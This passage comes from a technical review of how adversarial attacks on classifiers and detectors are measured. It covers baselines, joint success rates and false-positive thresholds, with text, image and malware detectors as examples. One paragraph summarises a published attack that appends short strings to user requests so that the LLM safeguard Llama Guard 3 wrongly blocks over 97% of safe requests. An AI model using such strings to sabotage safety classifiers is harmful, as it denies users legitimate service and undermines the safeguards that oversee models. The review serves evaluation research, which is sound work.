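Only the first row is a direct comparison, because the RedHerring test contained no PWWS texts. The implied TPR is an estimate. Averaged over the three AG News classifiers, it is 96.7%, close to the 96.8% of PWWS texts that Rusert elsewhere reports FGWS caught. For WDR with ALBERT, however, the calculation gives an impossible 101.9%, so the two tests can't have used the same unaltered texts and the same detectors throughout.

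A mixed baseline can also make the attack look weaker. UAPAD with RoBERTa on IMDB scored 87.4% on unaltered texts but 77.0% on the mixture, because it missed many PWWS texts. RedHerring lowered the score to 65.2%, which is 22.2 points below the correct baseline (unaltered texts) but 11.8 below the mixed one. Using the mixed baseline would therefore hide almost half of the effect.

Researchers in this field often test detectors on equal numbers of adversarial and unaltered texts, as Mozes and colleagues and Mosca and colleagues did. Such a mixture works for comparing detectors, but it can't supply the baseline for an attack that only creates false alarms.

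The ratio of attacked to clean texts affects some measures more than others. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector called RDE on even and uneven mixtures. For one attack on IMDB reviews, F1, which combines the TPR with precision (the share of flagged texts that are really attacked), fell from 95.0% on an even mixture to 73.7% with about one attacked text for every nine clean ones. The TPR stayed at 98.8% and the AUROC barely changed. The detector still recognised attacks as well as before, but it had many more clean texts on which it could raise false alarms.

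The mixture was uneven because the attack was weak. In that test, the attack fooled the classifier about 11% of the time, and Yoo and colleagues kept all the clean texts but only the successful attacks. With so few attacked texts, the detector's F1 fell. A detector can therefore look worse on F1 simply because the attack rarely works.

### How many successes the attack added

RedHerring met its goal on 899 of 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes texts, meaning that the ALBERT classifier was right and the WDR detector raised an alarm. This count overstates the attack's effect, because WDR flagged 45.2% of the same texts before the attack. It flagged 94.0% afterwards, so the attack raised the rate by 48.8 percentage points.

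The 899 also needs a baseline, which is the number of unaltered texts that ALBERT labelled correctly and WDR flagged. Rusert doesn't report this number, but other results put bounds on it. Of the 1,000 unaltered texts, ALBERT labelled 848 correctly and WDR flagged 452, so the overlap is at least 848 + 452 − 1,000 = 300 texts and at most 452. The attack therefore raised the count by between 447 and 599.

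If WDR flagged texts equally often whether or not ALBERT classified them correctly, about 383 unaltered texts would be both correctly classified and flagged, and the attack would have added about 516. But WDR relies on how the classifier's output changes, and it might flag more of the texts that are hard to classify. The overlap would then be smaller and the attack's contribution larger. The missing count of texts in the overlap would settle this. It would matter less on AG News with ALBERT and FGWS, where both models did better on unaltered text. There the attack met its goal on 673 texts, and the baseline must be between 123 and 181.

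Researchers can also avoid the problem by attacking only items that the detector originally let through. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) defines the attack's goal this way. The attack adds a short string to a user's requests so that a safeguard, a system that blocks unsafe requests to a language model, also blocks safe ones. It succeeds only if the safeguard blocks a request that it would have accepted without the string. The baseline false alarm rate is therefore zero, and the success rate equals the increase in false alarms. Strings of about 30 characters made the safeguard Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of safe requests.

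Applying their rule to Rotten Tomatoes would leave the 548 texts that WDR had not flagged before the attack. Only 60 texts were still unflagged after it, so at least 488 of the 548 must have become flagged, a success rate of at least 89%. The same result can therefore be reported as an 89.9% success rate on all texts, a rise of 48.8 percentage points in the false alarm rate, or a success rate of at least 89% on the texts where success was still possible. The first and last figures are close only by coincidence, because they count different texts and different outcomes.

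Zhang and colleagues don't need a baseline for a second model, because a blocked request harms the user directly. RedHerring's harm depends on a moderator seeing that the classifier was right, so the measurement has to include the classifier's accuracy.

### Why the classifier gets better under attack

ALBERT's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes rose from 84.8% to 93.0% when RedHerring attacked WDR. Rusert attributes rises like this to how the attack chooses words. It rejects a word that would make the classifier fail, but it can keep one that happens to correct a mistake. ALBERT had misclassified 152 of the unaltered texts, and the attack must have corrected at least 82 of them.

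The rise in accuracy doesn't make the attack a way to improve classifiers, because the attacker picks helpful words using the correct label, which a website screening new posts doesn't have. The largest rise, from 55.7% to 84.9%, was for DistilBERT on SST-2 when the attack targeted FGWS. That classifier started out little better than guessing, and this one case lifts the average rise for FGWS from 5.8 to 7.8 points.

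Rusert also ran a version of the attack that ignored the classifier and tried only to set off the detector. On Rotten Tomatoes with ALBERT and WDR, it raised almost as many alarms, but more of them fell on texts that the classifier got wrong:

| Texts | Classifier accuracy | Detector accuracy | Flagged texts that the classifier got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.8% | 54.8% | 0 to 152 of 452 |
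| RedHerring | 93.0% | 6.0% | 41 of 940 |
| Detector-only attack | 82.3% | 7.1% | 106 to 177 of 929 |

The last column follows from the other results. Under the detector-only attack, between 11% and 19% of the alarms pointed to a real classifier mistake, compared with 4% under RedHerring. A moderator would therefore have more reason to trust the detector under the detector-only attack, but detector accuracy alone can't distinguish the two attacks because it is nearly the same in both.

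The detector-only attack should be at least as good as RedHerring at setting off the detector, since it has one fewer condition to meet. Rusert found that it was usually slightly better. But on AG News with ALBERT and WDR, it left detector accuracy at 71.8%, while RedHerring reduced it to 60.9%. The search for words must therefore have missed better options in at least some cases, and a more thorough attacker could probably cause larger drops than Rusert measured.

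### Whether these alarms are false

RedHerring alters every text to mislead a machine, so it is reasonable to ask whether flagging one is a mistake. The developers of the three detectors would not all agree. Mosca and colleagues define an adversarial text as one that changes the classifier's prediction, so a RedHerring text that leaves the prediction unchanged would not qualify. Mozes and colleagues measure the TPR on successful attacks and the FPR on unaltered texts, and RedHerring texts belong to neither group.

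Gao and colleagues tested UAPAD in two ways. In the easier test, the attacked texts were only those that had fooled the classifier. In the harder test, which they consider closer to real use, failed attacks also counted as attacked texts. If we score RedHerring by the harder test, every flag on an altered text counts as a correct detection. FGWS on AG News would then have a TPR of 68.5% and an FPR of 18.1%. The difference is still 50.4 points, but it now measures how well the detector separates attacked texts from ordinary ones instead of the damage from the attack.

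Rusert's scoring suits a website that uses a detector only to catch the classifier's mistakes, because every other alarm wastes a moderator's time. Other users may want to know about failed attacks. Yoo and colleagues describe a company that collects reviews to learn what customers think, and would rather discard a manipulated review even if the classifier labeled it correctly. They also point out that some failed attacks are nearly identical to clean texts, so it is unreasonable to expect a detector to find them all.

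To test the effect on people, Rusert had three annotators label 40 texts of each type. They saw each text with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict, and decided whether an attack had taken place.

| Type of text | Agreement with the detector |
|---|---|
| RedHerring | 41% |
| PWWS | 67% |
| Unaltered | 87% |

People agreed with the detector 46 percentage points less often on RedHerring texts than on unaltered texts. But they also disagreed with it on a third of the PWWS texts, perhaps because a changed word is easy to overlook. The 26-point gap between the two attacks is therefore a better estimate of the effect specific to RedHerring. With only 40 texts of each type, each percentage could easily be off by 10 points or more, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

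The instructions also mixed two questions. They began with whether someone had modified the text to trick the classifier into giving the wrong label, and ended with whether an attacker had modified it. For a RedHerring text, the answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. People did disagree with the detector more often on these texts, but they weren't asked whether they trusted it less or would stop using it.

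### Measuring defences against false alarms

Rusert tried adversarial training, which means adding attacked examples to the training data. He trained WDR on RedHerring texts from Rotten Tomatoes, attacked the new detector and compared it with the original on 500 further texts. For RoBERTa, the original detector ended at 11.0% accuracy and the retrained one at 16.4%, a gain of 5.4 points. The retrained detector also started lower, at 75.1% compared with 77.1%, so its accuracy dropped by 58.7 points while the original's dropped by 66.1, a difference of 7.4.

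| Classifier | Starting score, original → retrained | Score under attack, original → retrained | Gain under attack | Reduction in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 77.1 → 75.1 | 11.0 → 16.4 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| ALBERT | 55.5 → 60.1 | 2.8 → 11.6 | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| T5 | 75.7 → 73.2 | 4.0 → 12.4 | 8.4 | 10.9 |

ALBERT benefits most from retraining by one measure and least by the other. The gain under attack is the better measure because the reduction in the drop also grows when a defence makes the model do worse without an attack, as in the invented car example. RoBERTa's drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 5.4 were gained under attack and 2.0 were lost when there was no attack.

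Even the gain under attack is hard to interpret, because the starting scores come from the half-attacked test set. A retrained detector could score 75.1% there by catching every PWWS text but wrongly flagging 49.8% of ordinary texts, or by flagging no ordinary texts but catching only 50.2% of PWWS texts. If retraining made WDR less likely to flag any text, its score on RedHerring texts would rise even if it had learned nothing about the attack. Separate results for unaltered and PWWS texts would show whether that happened.

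Rusert's other defence cancels an alarm when the classifier is very confident in its label. On AG News, with a cut-off of about 90% confidence, the average accuracy of FGWS on RedHerring texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while its detection of PWWS texts fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. The defence appears to undo almost all of the damage, since FGWS without this check averaged 83.3% on unaltered texts. The size of the remaining effect is unknown, though, because the check can also cancel false alarms on unaltered texts, and Rusert doesn't report the higher baseline that would result. The test was also non-adaptive, because he reused texts from the earlier attacks.

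Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences against their false-alarm attack on language-model safeguards. The defences made the attack less successful, but on ordinary data, with no attack, the safeguards' true positive rate fell below 30% and their false positive rate rose above 10%.

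## Attacks that must fool the classifier and the detector together

Most attackers want the classifier to give a wrong label and the detector to raise no alarm. The joint success rate is the share of attacks that achieve both. RedHerring instead succeeds when the classifier is right and the detector raises an alarm.

Separate success rates against the classifier and the detector can hide how often an attack fools both. Suppose an attack makes the classifier misread 50 of 100 road signs, and the detector flags 50 of the same 100. The attack never succeeds if the detector flags the 50 misread signs, but succeeds 50 times if it flags the other 50. If the classifier misreads a share *m* of the attacked inputs and the detector flags a share *d*, the joint success rate is at least *m* − *d* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *m* and 1 − *d*.

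The exact value comes from the rule for conditional probability:

P(wrong and undetected) = P(wrong) × P(undetected, given wrong)

joint success rate = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate on successful attacks)

The detection rate has to come from successful attacks only. In the example, using the rate for all attacked signs would give 50% × 50% = 25%, but the true share of attacks that fool both the classifier and the detector could be anything from 0% to 50%. The rate for all attacked signs is safe to use if the detector flags successful and failed attacks equally often, or if nearly every attack fools the classifier, which makes the two rates almost the same.

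Unlike a detection rate, the joint success rate can also be computed for the undefended model. That model has no detector to flag wrong labels, so its joint success rate equals the attack success rate (ASR). Researchers can therefore compare a whole defence, including its detector, with the undefended model.

### A poor detection rate in a strong defence

Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020) made this comparison for a two-part defence in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*. The first part adds the output of a watermark decoder, a program that looks for hidden patterns in an image, to the classifier's output. An attack that follows the slope of the combined output tends to drift towards one of these patterns, called attractors. Some attacks get stuck on the way and never change the label. The second part is a detector that looks for images unusually close to a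 pattern.

They measured detection only on images that the classifier got wrong, so the formula applies. Some of their results are:

| Attack | Image set | ASR, undefended | ASR with attractors | Detection rate on successful attacks | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAP | MNIST | 39.5% | 0.3% | 66.7% | 0.1% |
| OM | MNIST | 100.0% | 96.4% | 87.8% | 11.8% |
| UAP | CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 87.0% | 94.4% | 4.9% |
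| DeepFool | CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 98.1% | 1.9% |

UAP on MNIST fools both the classifier and the detector only 0.1% of the time. The detector misses a third of the attacks that fool the classifier, but hardly any attacks do. OM gets past both about a hundred times as often, even though the detector catches a larger share of its successes. Detection rates alone would make the defence look weakest against UAP on MNIST.

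The comparison with the undefended model also shows how much each part of the defence reduced attack success. Against UAP on MNIST, the attractors reduced it by 39.2 percentage points and the detector by another 0.2, so a test of the detector alone would miss nearly all of the protection. Against OM, the attractors reduced it by 3.6 points and the detector by 84.6.

These attacks ignored the detector, and the attacker didn't know that the model had two parts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could see both parts would simply extract the original classifier. The results are therefore only a non-adaptive baseline.

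### The threshold behind a joint success rate

Like a detection rate, a joint success rate means little without the detector's false positive rate (FPR). The results above are for an FPR of 5%. When Zhang, Chang and Lee lowered it to 0.5%, keeping the attacks and the classifier the same, the joint success rate of one attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 8.3% to 13.7%, and another's rose from 10.4% to 18.9%.

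Malinin and Gales had proposed the joint success rate two years earlier, because the standard ROC curve gives a system no credit for attacks that fail to change the label. They tested it on Prior Networks, which are trained to give high uncertainty for unfamiliar images so that a detector can flag them. Under the stronger non-adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, the joint success rate exceeded 90% for an ordinary network and peaked at 15% for a Prior Network also trained on attacked images.

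Those percentages are measured at an unusual threshold, where the joint success rate equals the share of clean images that the detector rejects. The system with the 15% success rate therefore also rejects 15% of clean images. With the ordinary network, the detector would reject more than 90% of clean images while more than 90% of attacks succeeded. It must have rated attacked images as more normal than clean ones, and Malinin and Gales point out that reversing its decisions would improve it.

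At a 5% FPR, the joint success rate against the best Prior Network would be at least 15%, because rejecting fewer images can only let more attacks through. How much higher it would be depends on the rest of the curve, so it would be a mistake to rank this defence against the attractors by comparing 15% with the percentages in the table.

The definition of a successful attack can differ within a single paper too. Malinin and Gales's adaptive attack aimed to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes, which would change the label without changing the uncertainty. It produced the intended label almost every time on the ordinary network and about 40% of the time on the best Prior Network. This 40% can't be compared with the 15% success rate from before the attack was adapted. The 15% includes any wrong label that escapes the detector, while the 40% includes only one particular wrong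 label, even on images that the detector would catch.

### Strong attacks that are easy to detect

A stronger attack is usually allowed to change the image more, which helps to fool the classifier but can also make the image easier to detect. In their review of defences, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) warn that attack success may not keep rising with strength once a detector is in place. Attacks on the best Prior Network, for example, came close to the 15% peak only within a narrow range of alteration sizes.

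An attack that performs best against an undefended model may do badly against a defended one. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* They used AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that are still classified correctly. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, uses AutoAttack to measure how accurate each classifier remains under attack.

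Their simple detector uses a Fourier transform to split the image into coarse and fine patterns, and a small model learns which combinations indicate an attack. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with a version of the detector that takes only the image as input and uses a random forest (a collection of decision trees) as the small model. The last column is our calculation from the paper's F1 scores, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

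| Attack | ASR, undefended | Attacks missed by the detector | Joint success rate | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| AutoAttack | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| DeepFool | 100.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 42.0% |
| C&W | 100.0% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 56.0% |

AutoAttack, DeepFool and C&W all succeed 100% of the time against the undefended classifier. With the detector in place, AutoAttack never succeeds and the other two succeed about half the time. Lorenz and colleagues also tried a different small model and gave the detector access to the classifier's inner layers. Across all four versions, the joint success rate was between 0% and 7% for AutoAttack and between 41% and 55% for DeepFool and C&W.

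The implied FPRs suggest that the true gap is even larger. The detector flagged 57.3% of the C&W images but also 56.0% of the clean ones, so it was essentially guessing. It did little better on DeepFool, flagging 46.7% of attacked images and 42.0% of clean ones. The joint success rates of about 50% therefore reflect how often the detector raised an alarm and barely measure its ability to recognise these attacks. If it were still guessing at an FPR of 5%, it would miss 95% of the attacked images, and the joint success rate would be about 95%.

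The formula can be very misleading when the FPR is free to vary. On small ImageNet pictures, one version of the detector missed only 0.33% of DeepFool images. The attack always fooled the classifier, so the formula gives a joint success rate of 0.33% as well. The F1 score implies that the detector also flagged nearly every clean image, so this low rate is not evidence of a good defence. Lorenz and colleagues print an asterisk in place of the joint success rate.

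The joint success rate can also depend on image size. AutoAttack's rate against the random forest that sees only the image was 11.0% on ImageNet pictures 32 pixels wide, 4.3% at 64 pixels and 0.7% at 128. DeepFool's rate stayed at around 50% throughout.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack's usual setting, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8 out of 255, is unrealistically strong and makes RobustBench a doubtful guide to practical robustness. They tried smaller changes and report that other attacks still did better than AutoAttack against the detector. Their results show that attacks may rank differently on defended models than on undefended ones.

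The case against RobustBench itself is weaker, because its ranking is meant to show whether a classifier can be fooled within a fixed distance, and an image that fools the classifier is evidence of that even if a detector would flag it. AutoAttack also wasn't designed to evade the Fourier detector. DeepFool and C&W look for small changes even when there is no detector, which probably explains much of their advantage. An adaptive version of AutoAttack might do much better, as adaptive attacks did against the ten detectors from 2017.

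### TriScore and the choice of starting point

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested both kinds of attack and reported the joint success rate at a fixed false positive rate of 5%. TriScore detects images unlike those a classifier was trained on, and can be added to a trained classifier without retraining. It combines three signals: whether the classifier's evidence for the classes looks unusual, how close the image is to receiving a different label, and how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped.

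Gursoy and Mansard attached TriScore to four ImageNet classifiers: two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). The attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255. It tried to make the classifier wrong and TriScore less likely to flag the input, and a weight set the balance between these goals. At a weight of zero, the attack ignores the detector, which gives a non-adaptive baseline. They then tried five other weights.

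| Classifier | No attack (estimate) | Non-adaptive attack | Best adaptive attack | Gain from adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19–24% | 77.0% | 96.0% | 19.0 points |
| RegNet | 10–15% | 44.7% | 97.2% | 52.5 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 15–20% | 33.2% | 86.5% | 53.3 points |
| Swin-T | 14–19% | 16.3% | 99.3% | 83.0 points |

The gains run from 19 to 83 points, although the final success rates are all between 86% and 99%. ResNet-50 with TriScore has the smallest gain because the non-adaptive attack had already succeeded 77% of the time, leaving room for a rise of only 23 points. Its small gain therefore doesn't show that it resists adaptive attacks best.

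The no-attack column is needed because classifiers also make mistakes on clean images, and any mistake the detector misses counts towards the joint rate. The estimates come from how many clean images each classifier got right, apparently out of 2,000. Swin-T got 1,621 right, so it was wrong on about 19%. The detector flags about 5% of clean images, so it can catch at most about 5 percentage points of these errors, which leaves a joint rate between 14% and 19%.

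Swin-T's 16.3% under the non-adaptive attack falls within that range, so the attack may not have increased the number of undetected mistakes and may even have lowered it. On ResNet-50, the same kind of attack added at least 52 points. Compared with no attack, the best adaptive attack added between 66 and 88 points on all four classifiers, a much narrower spread than the gains in the table.

Gursoy and Mansard also give results for only the images that each classifier originally got right. This sets the no-attack baseline to exactly zero, just as counting only previously accepted requests did for the attack on language-model safeguards. It also allows a direct comparison with having no detector, using the same altered images:

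| Classifier | Wrong label | Wrong label and undetected | Stopped by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 96.0% | 3.8 points |
| RegNet | 100.0% | 97.2% | 2.8 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.7% | 85.1% | 14.6 points |
| Swin-T | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

The last column is the most useful for deciding whether TriScore protects against a well-informed attacker. On Swin-T, where adapting the attack made the most difference, TriScore stops fewer than one attack in a hundred. It does best on ViT-B/16, but a better search might reduce that result to the level of the other models, since the attack ran for only 40 steps without restarts and used an approximation for one of TriScore's three signals. Gursoy and Mansard say that TriScore is not robust to attackers who know about it, and they claim robustness only against non-adaptive attacks.

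The weight between the two goals also has a large effect. At the highest weight, the joint success rate fell to between 14.8% and 24.2%, below the non-adaptive baseline on three of the four classifiers. Those rates are close to each classifier's error rate on clean images (14.7% to 24.4%), so the attack had probably almost stopped fooling the classifier, and most of its "successes" were mistakes the classifier would have made anyway. A researcher who tried only that weight could have concluded that knowing about TriScore makes an attacker less effective.

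### Two non-adaptive baselines for the same detector

Miller and colleagues argue that attackers are less likely to know the detector than the classifier. If so, the non-adaptive result may be closer to what TriScore's owner should expect. But that result depends heavily on which non-adaptive attack the researchers choose.

Gursoy and Mansard's main experiments used ten non-adaptive attacks, against which TriScore's average AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.72, not far above chance. At an FPR of 5%, it flagged only 6.8% of the attacked images for Swin-T. If every attacked image had fooled the classifier, the joint success rate would have been 93.2%, compared with 16.3% in the table above. Adapting the attack would then appear to add 6.1 points instead of 83.0.

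| Classifier | Attacked images flagged in the main experiments | Highest possible joint success rate | Non-adaptive rate in the adaptive study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.2% | 86.8% | 77.0% |
| RegNet | 10.5% | 89.5% | 44.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 6.4% | 93.6% | 33.2% |
| Swin-T | 6.8% | 93.2% | 16.3% |

The true rates in the main experiments may be lower, because some of the ten attacks may often have failed to change the label. The two experiments also used different attacks, and the one in the adaptive study may have pushed images much further than necessary, which would make them easier to detect. That would fit the pattern Lorenz and colleagues found with AutoAttack. Whatever the reason, the 83-point gain on Swin-T depends on a non-adaptive attack that TriScore caught unusually well. The adaptive attack's 99.3% does not depend on the choice of non-adaptive attack, so it is the safer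 number for judging the detector.

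## Malware detectors, where the model under attack is itself the detector

A malware detector classifies files as malicious or benign. When an attacker alters a malicious file so that the detector labels it benign, the attack has both caused a wrong label and avoided detection, so the attack success rate (ASR) is also the joint success rate.

The true positive rate (TPR) has a slightly different meaning here. It is the share of malicious files, altered or not, that the model flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that it flags. The TPR on unaltered malware is therefore the baseline for both the model's accuracy on malware and its detection rate. Unlike the undefended road-sign classifier, an undefended malware detector has a TPR, so researchers can compare its detection rate directly with a defended model's.

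### Which files count as attempts

Detectors miss some malware even without an attack, and papers differ on how to count these files. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which introduces an attack called MalGuise, leaves them out. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of originally detected files that evade the detector after the attack alters them. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, divide by all malware and count every altered file that the classifier labels benign, including any it missed before the attack.

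Here is an invented example with two models and 1,000 malicious files:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Lost under attack | 90 | 30 |
| Still caught | 810 | 570 |
| ASR among files caught before | 10% | 5% |
| ASR among all malware | 19% | 43% |

Model B looks twice as robust if only caught files count, but it lets through 430 malicious files and Model A lets through 190. The two rates fit together as follows, provided that files missed before the attack stay missed:

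TPR under attack = TPR before the attack × (1 − ASR among files caught before)

For Model A this gives 90% × 90% = 81%, and for Model B 60% × 95% = 57%. The ASR among caught files measures only the attack's effect. The ASR among all malware measures how much malware gets through, which is already 40% for Model B before any attack.

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) report a real case on a smaller scale in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*. They ran detectors on the same 500 malicious files before and after an attack that pads them with pieces of harmless programs. An undefended network caught 475 files before the attack and 469 after it. A defended version, which masks random bytes in 20 copies of each file and takes a majority vote, caught 495 before and 485 after. The defended network therefore had a higher ASR among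 the files it caught before the attack (2.0% compared with 1.3%), yet it missed 15 altered files while the undefended one missed 31. It was also more accurate on the full test set, which includes benign files, so it didn't catch more malware by flagging everything.

A third way of counting combines the other two. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) counts a success only if the detector flagged the original file, but calculates its "evasion rate" by dividing the successes by all the files submitted. Two of the same researchers had defined "evasion rate" differently in *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023), where they first discarded the files that the detector already missed.

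For a malware family called Strab, Jurečková and colleagues report that an undefended detector caught 89% of unaltered malware and had an evasion rate of 77.36%. These percentages fit a test set of 53 malicious files, of which the detector caught 47 before the attack and lost 41 to it. The same result can then be reported in three ways:

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| New misses among files caught before | 41/47 = 87% |
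| New misses among all files | 41/53 = 77% |
| All misses among all files | 47/53 = 89% |

For another family, DCRat, the detector caught 96% of the unaltered malware, and the evasion rate was also 96%. The attack therefore succeeded on every file that the detector had originally caught. The detector had missed the remaining 4% before they were altered, so they are not evidence that it resisted the attack.

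The paper also gives the undefended detector a recall (the same as TPR) of 0.50 on Strab's "adversarial test set". This set contains both unaltered and altered malware, so the recall partly reflects how well the detector catches unaltered files. The numbers fit a set of all 53 originals and only the 41 successful alterations, since 47 detections out of 94 files is 0.50. If the attacker had altered all the malware, the detector would have caught about 6 of the 53 files, or 11%.

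The paper's main finding still holds. Its best defence, which retrains the detector on new attacks over several rounds, caught 52 of the 53 unaltered Strab files and missed one more under attack. The ASR against it is between 1.9% and 3.8% however one counts. The choice of denominator matters most when a detector misses a lot of malware even without an attack.

### The common malware set

Malware changes over time, so a detector trained on old files gets worse at catching new ones. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied AdvDA, a detector that is retrained monthly to counter this drift. It converts each Windows program into an image and classifies the image. For each of five test months, August to December, they trained it on malware from March to May 2024 plus 500 files from the month before the test month.

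The two attacks used were PGD and MalGuise. PGD has full access to the model and makes small changes across the whole image, without having to produce a working program. MalGuise has access only to the model's score and rearranges the program itself without changing what it does.

All five defence variants continue AdvDA's training on attacked versions of the newer files. They differ in which attack they use and how they treat the older files. Of the three that use PGD, "DART (clean)" leaves the older files unaltered, "DART (adv)" alters them to cause wrong labels, and "DART (kl)" alters them to move the model's prediction as far as possible from its original value. The other two use MalGuise and either leave the older files unaltered ("clean") or attack them too ("adv").

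Li and colleagues set every model's threshold at a fixed FPR, using 0.5%, 1% and 2% in turn. At the same FPR, the models still catch different malware. If each model faced attacks only on its own catches, the ASRs would describe different files, and a model that caught only the most obvious malware might look robust because its files were easy. Li and colleagues therefore attacked only the "common malware set", the files that all nine models in the study detected. (The nine are the undefended AdvDA, the two MalGuise variants, and the three DART variants trained at two strengths each.)

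The results below are averages over the five months and three thresholds. They cover the DART variants trained at the lower strength and PGD at the same strength. The last column is a rough estimate from the formula above.

| Model | TPR, no attack | ASR, PGD | ASR, MalGuise | Estimated TPR under MalGuise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDA, undefended | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% | 61% |
| DART (clean) | 68.4% | 28.6% | 15.0% | 58% |
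| DART (adv) | 66.6% | 3.2% | 13.8% | 57% |
| DART (kl) | 69.0% | 3.7% | 11.6% | 61% |
| MalGuise (clean) | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% | 66% |
| MalGuise (adv) | 31.3% | 100% | 3.2% | 30% |

Training against one attack gave little or no protection from the other. DART (adv) is worth using against PGD. It stops nearly all PGD attacks, which always beat the undefended model, and it lowers TPR by less than 4 points when there is no attack.

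Against the MalGuise attack, the variant with the lowest ASR, MalGuise (adv), is by far the worst detector. It misses more than two thirds of malware before any attack, so it can't catch more than 31.3% during one. The undefended model's detection rate would fall that low only if the attack succeeded on 55% of the files the model normally catches, over four times the measured rate. Li and colleagues therefore report the TPR without an attack next to each ASR. They recommend MalGuise (clean), which also takes far less time to train.

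The common set makes the ASRs comparable because every model is attacked on the same files, but it excludes any file that even one model misses. For the invented models, it would contain between 500 and 600 files. It would exclude at least 300 of the 900 files that Model A catches, and Model A's ASR would not reflect those detections.

The study's common sets were small. At the 0.5% FPR, the September set had 54 files, from a month with 1,337 malware samples. Over the five months, the common set contained 9% of the malware samples at the 0.5% FPR and 31% at the 2% FPR. Some of this reduction may be because MalGuise works only on 32-bit programs.

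The weakest model has the most influence on which files remain. Dropping MalGuise (adv) from the comparison would probably enlarge the set considerably, and the ASRs of the other eight models could change even though those models stayed the same. Li and colleagues point out that the remaining files are also the ones the models detect most confidently. These files are probably harder than average to disguise. If so, the 12.9% for the undefended model is too low for all the malware it catches, and the estimates in the last column are too high.

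The 12.9% would also be too low if the attack were faulty, so Li and colleagues tried MalGuise on MalConv, a different detector that reads raw bytes. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, which suggests that AdvDA is harder for it to fool. The result varied a lot by month, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The gap between the two MalGuise variants, 5.1% and 3.2%, is smaller than the monthly variation in either.

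### Files that the detector sets aside

Some malware detectors have a second detector that looks for signs of tampering. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) tests five such systems on Android apps. If the main model labels an app malicious, that label stands. If the main model labels the app benign but the second detector flags it, the researchers apply one of two rules. The "deferred" rule sets the app aside for further analysis and excludes it from the accuracy calculation. The "conservative" rule counts it as malicious.

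The choice of rule changes the baseline before any attack begins:

| System | Accuracy, deferred | Apps set aside | Accuracy, conservative | FPR, deferred → conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN+ | 98.12% | 4.98% | 96.19% | 2.23% → 6.22% |
| PAD-SMA | 95.62% | 4.56% | 94.43% | 7.86% → 10.43% |

DNN+ adds a class for tampered apps to an ordinary network. PAD-SMA has a separate second detector, and its developers trained both parts on attacked apps. The baseline, an ordinary undefended network, was 97.38% accurate. DNN+ appears to raise accuracy by 0.74 points under the deferred rule and lower it by 1.19 points under the conservative rule.

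Out of every 100 apps, DNN+ set aside about 5 and correctly labelled 93.2 of the other 95.02 (98.12%). Counting the apps set aside as malicious raises the number of correct labels to 96.2, so about 3 of the 5 must have been malicious and 2 benign. The undefended network had to label all 100, including the hard ones, so a fairer baseline for the 98.12% would let it set aside the 5% of apps it was least sure about.

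The two rules give almost opposite results under attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered 3,104 malicious apps with an attack that ignored the second detector, and PAD-SMA's main model labelled every one benign. The second detector flagged 96.68% of them, leaving about 103 unflagged. The ASR is 100% under the deferred rule, which counts only those 103 apps, and 3.32% under the conservative rule, which counts all 3,104. PAD-SMA's TPR falls from a baseline of 99.1% to zero under the deferred rule, and from a baseline of 99.2% to 96.7% under the conservative rule.

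Under the conservative rule, PAD-SMA also missed 0.81% of unaltered malware, or about 25 of the 3,104 apps. The attack may therefore have caused only about three quarters of the 103 misses.

All five systems had an ASR of 100% under the deferred rule, including one whose second detector flagged only 2.09% of the attacked apps. An ASR calculated this way doesn't show whether the second detector is good or useless, because it leaves out every app that detector flags. The deferred rule suits a company whose analysts examine the flagged apps, but the share of apps set aside then has to be reported with the ASR. The conservative rule suits a company that blocks flagged apps automatically, but it gives a higher FPR.

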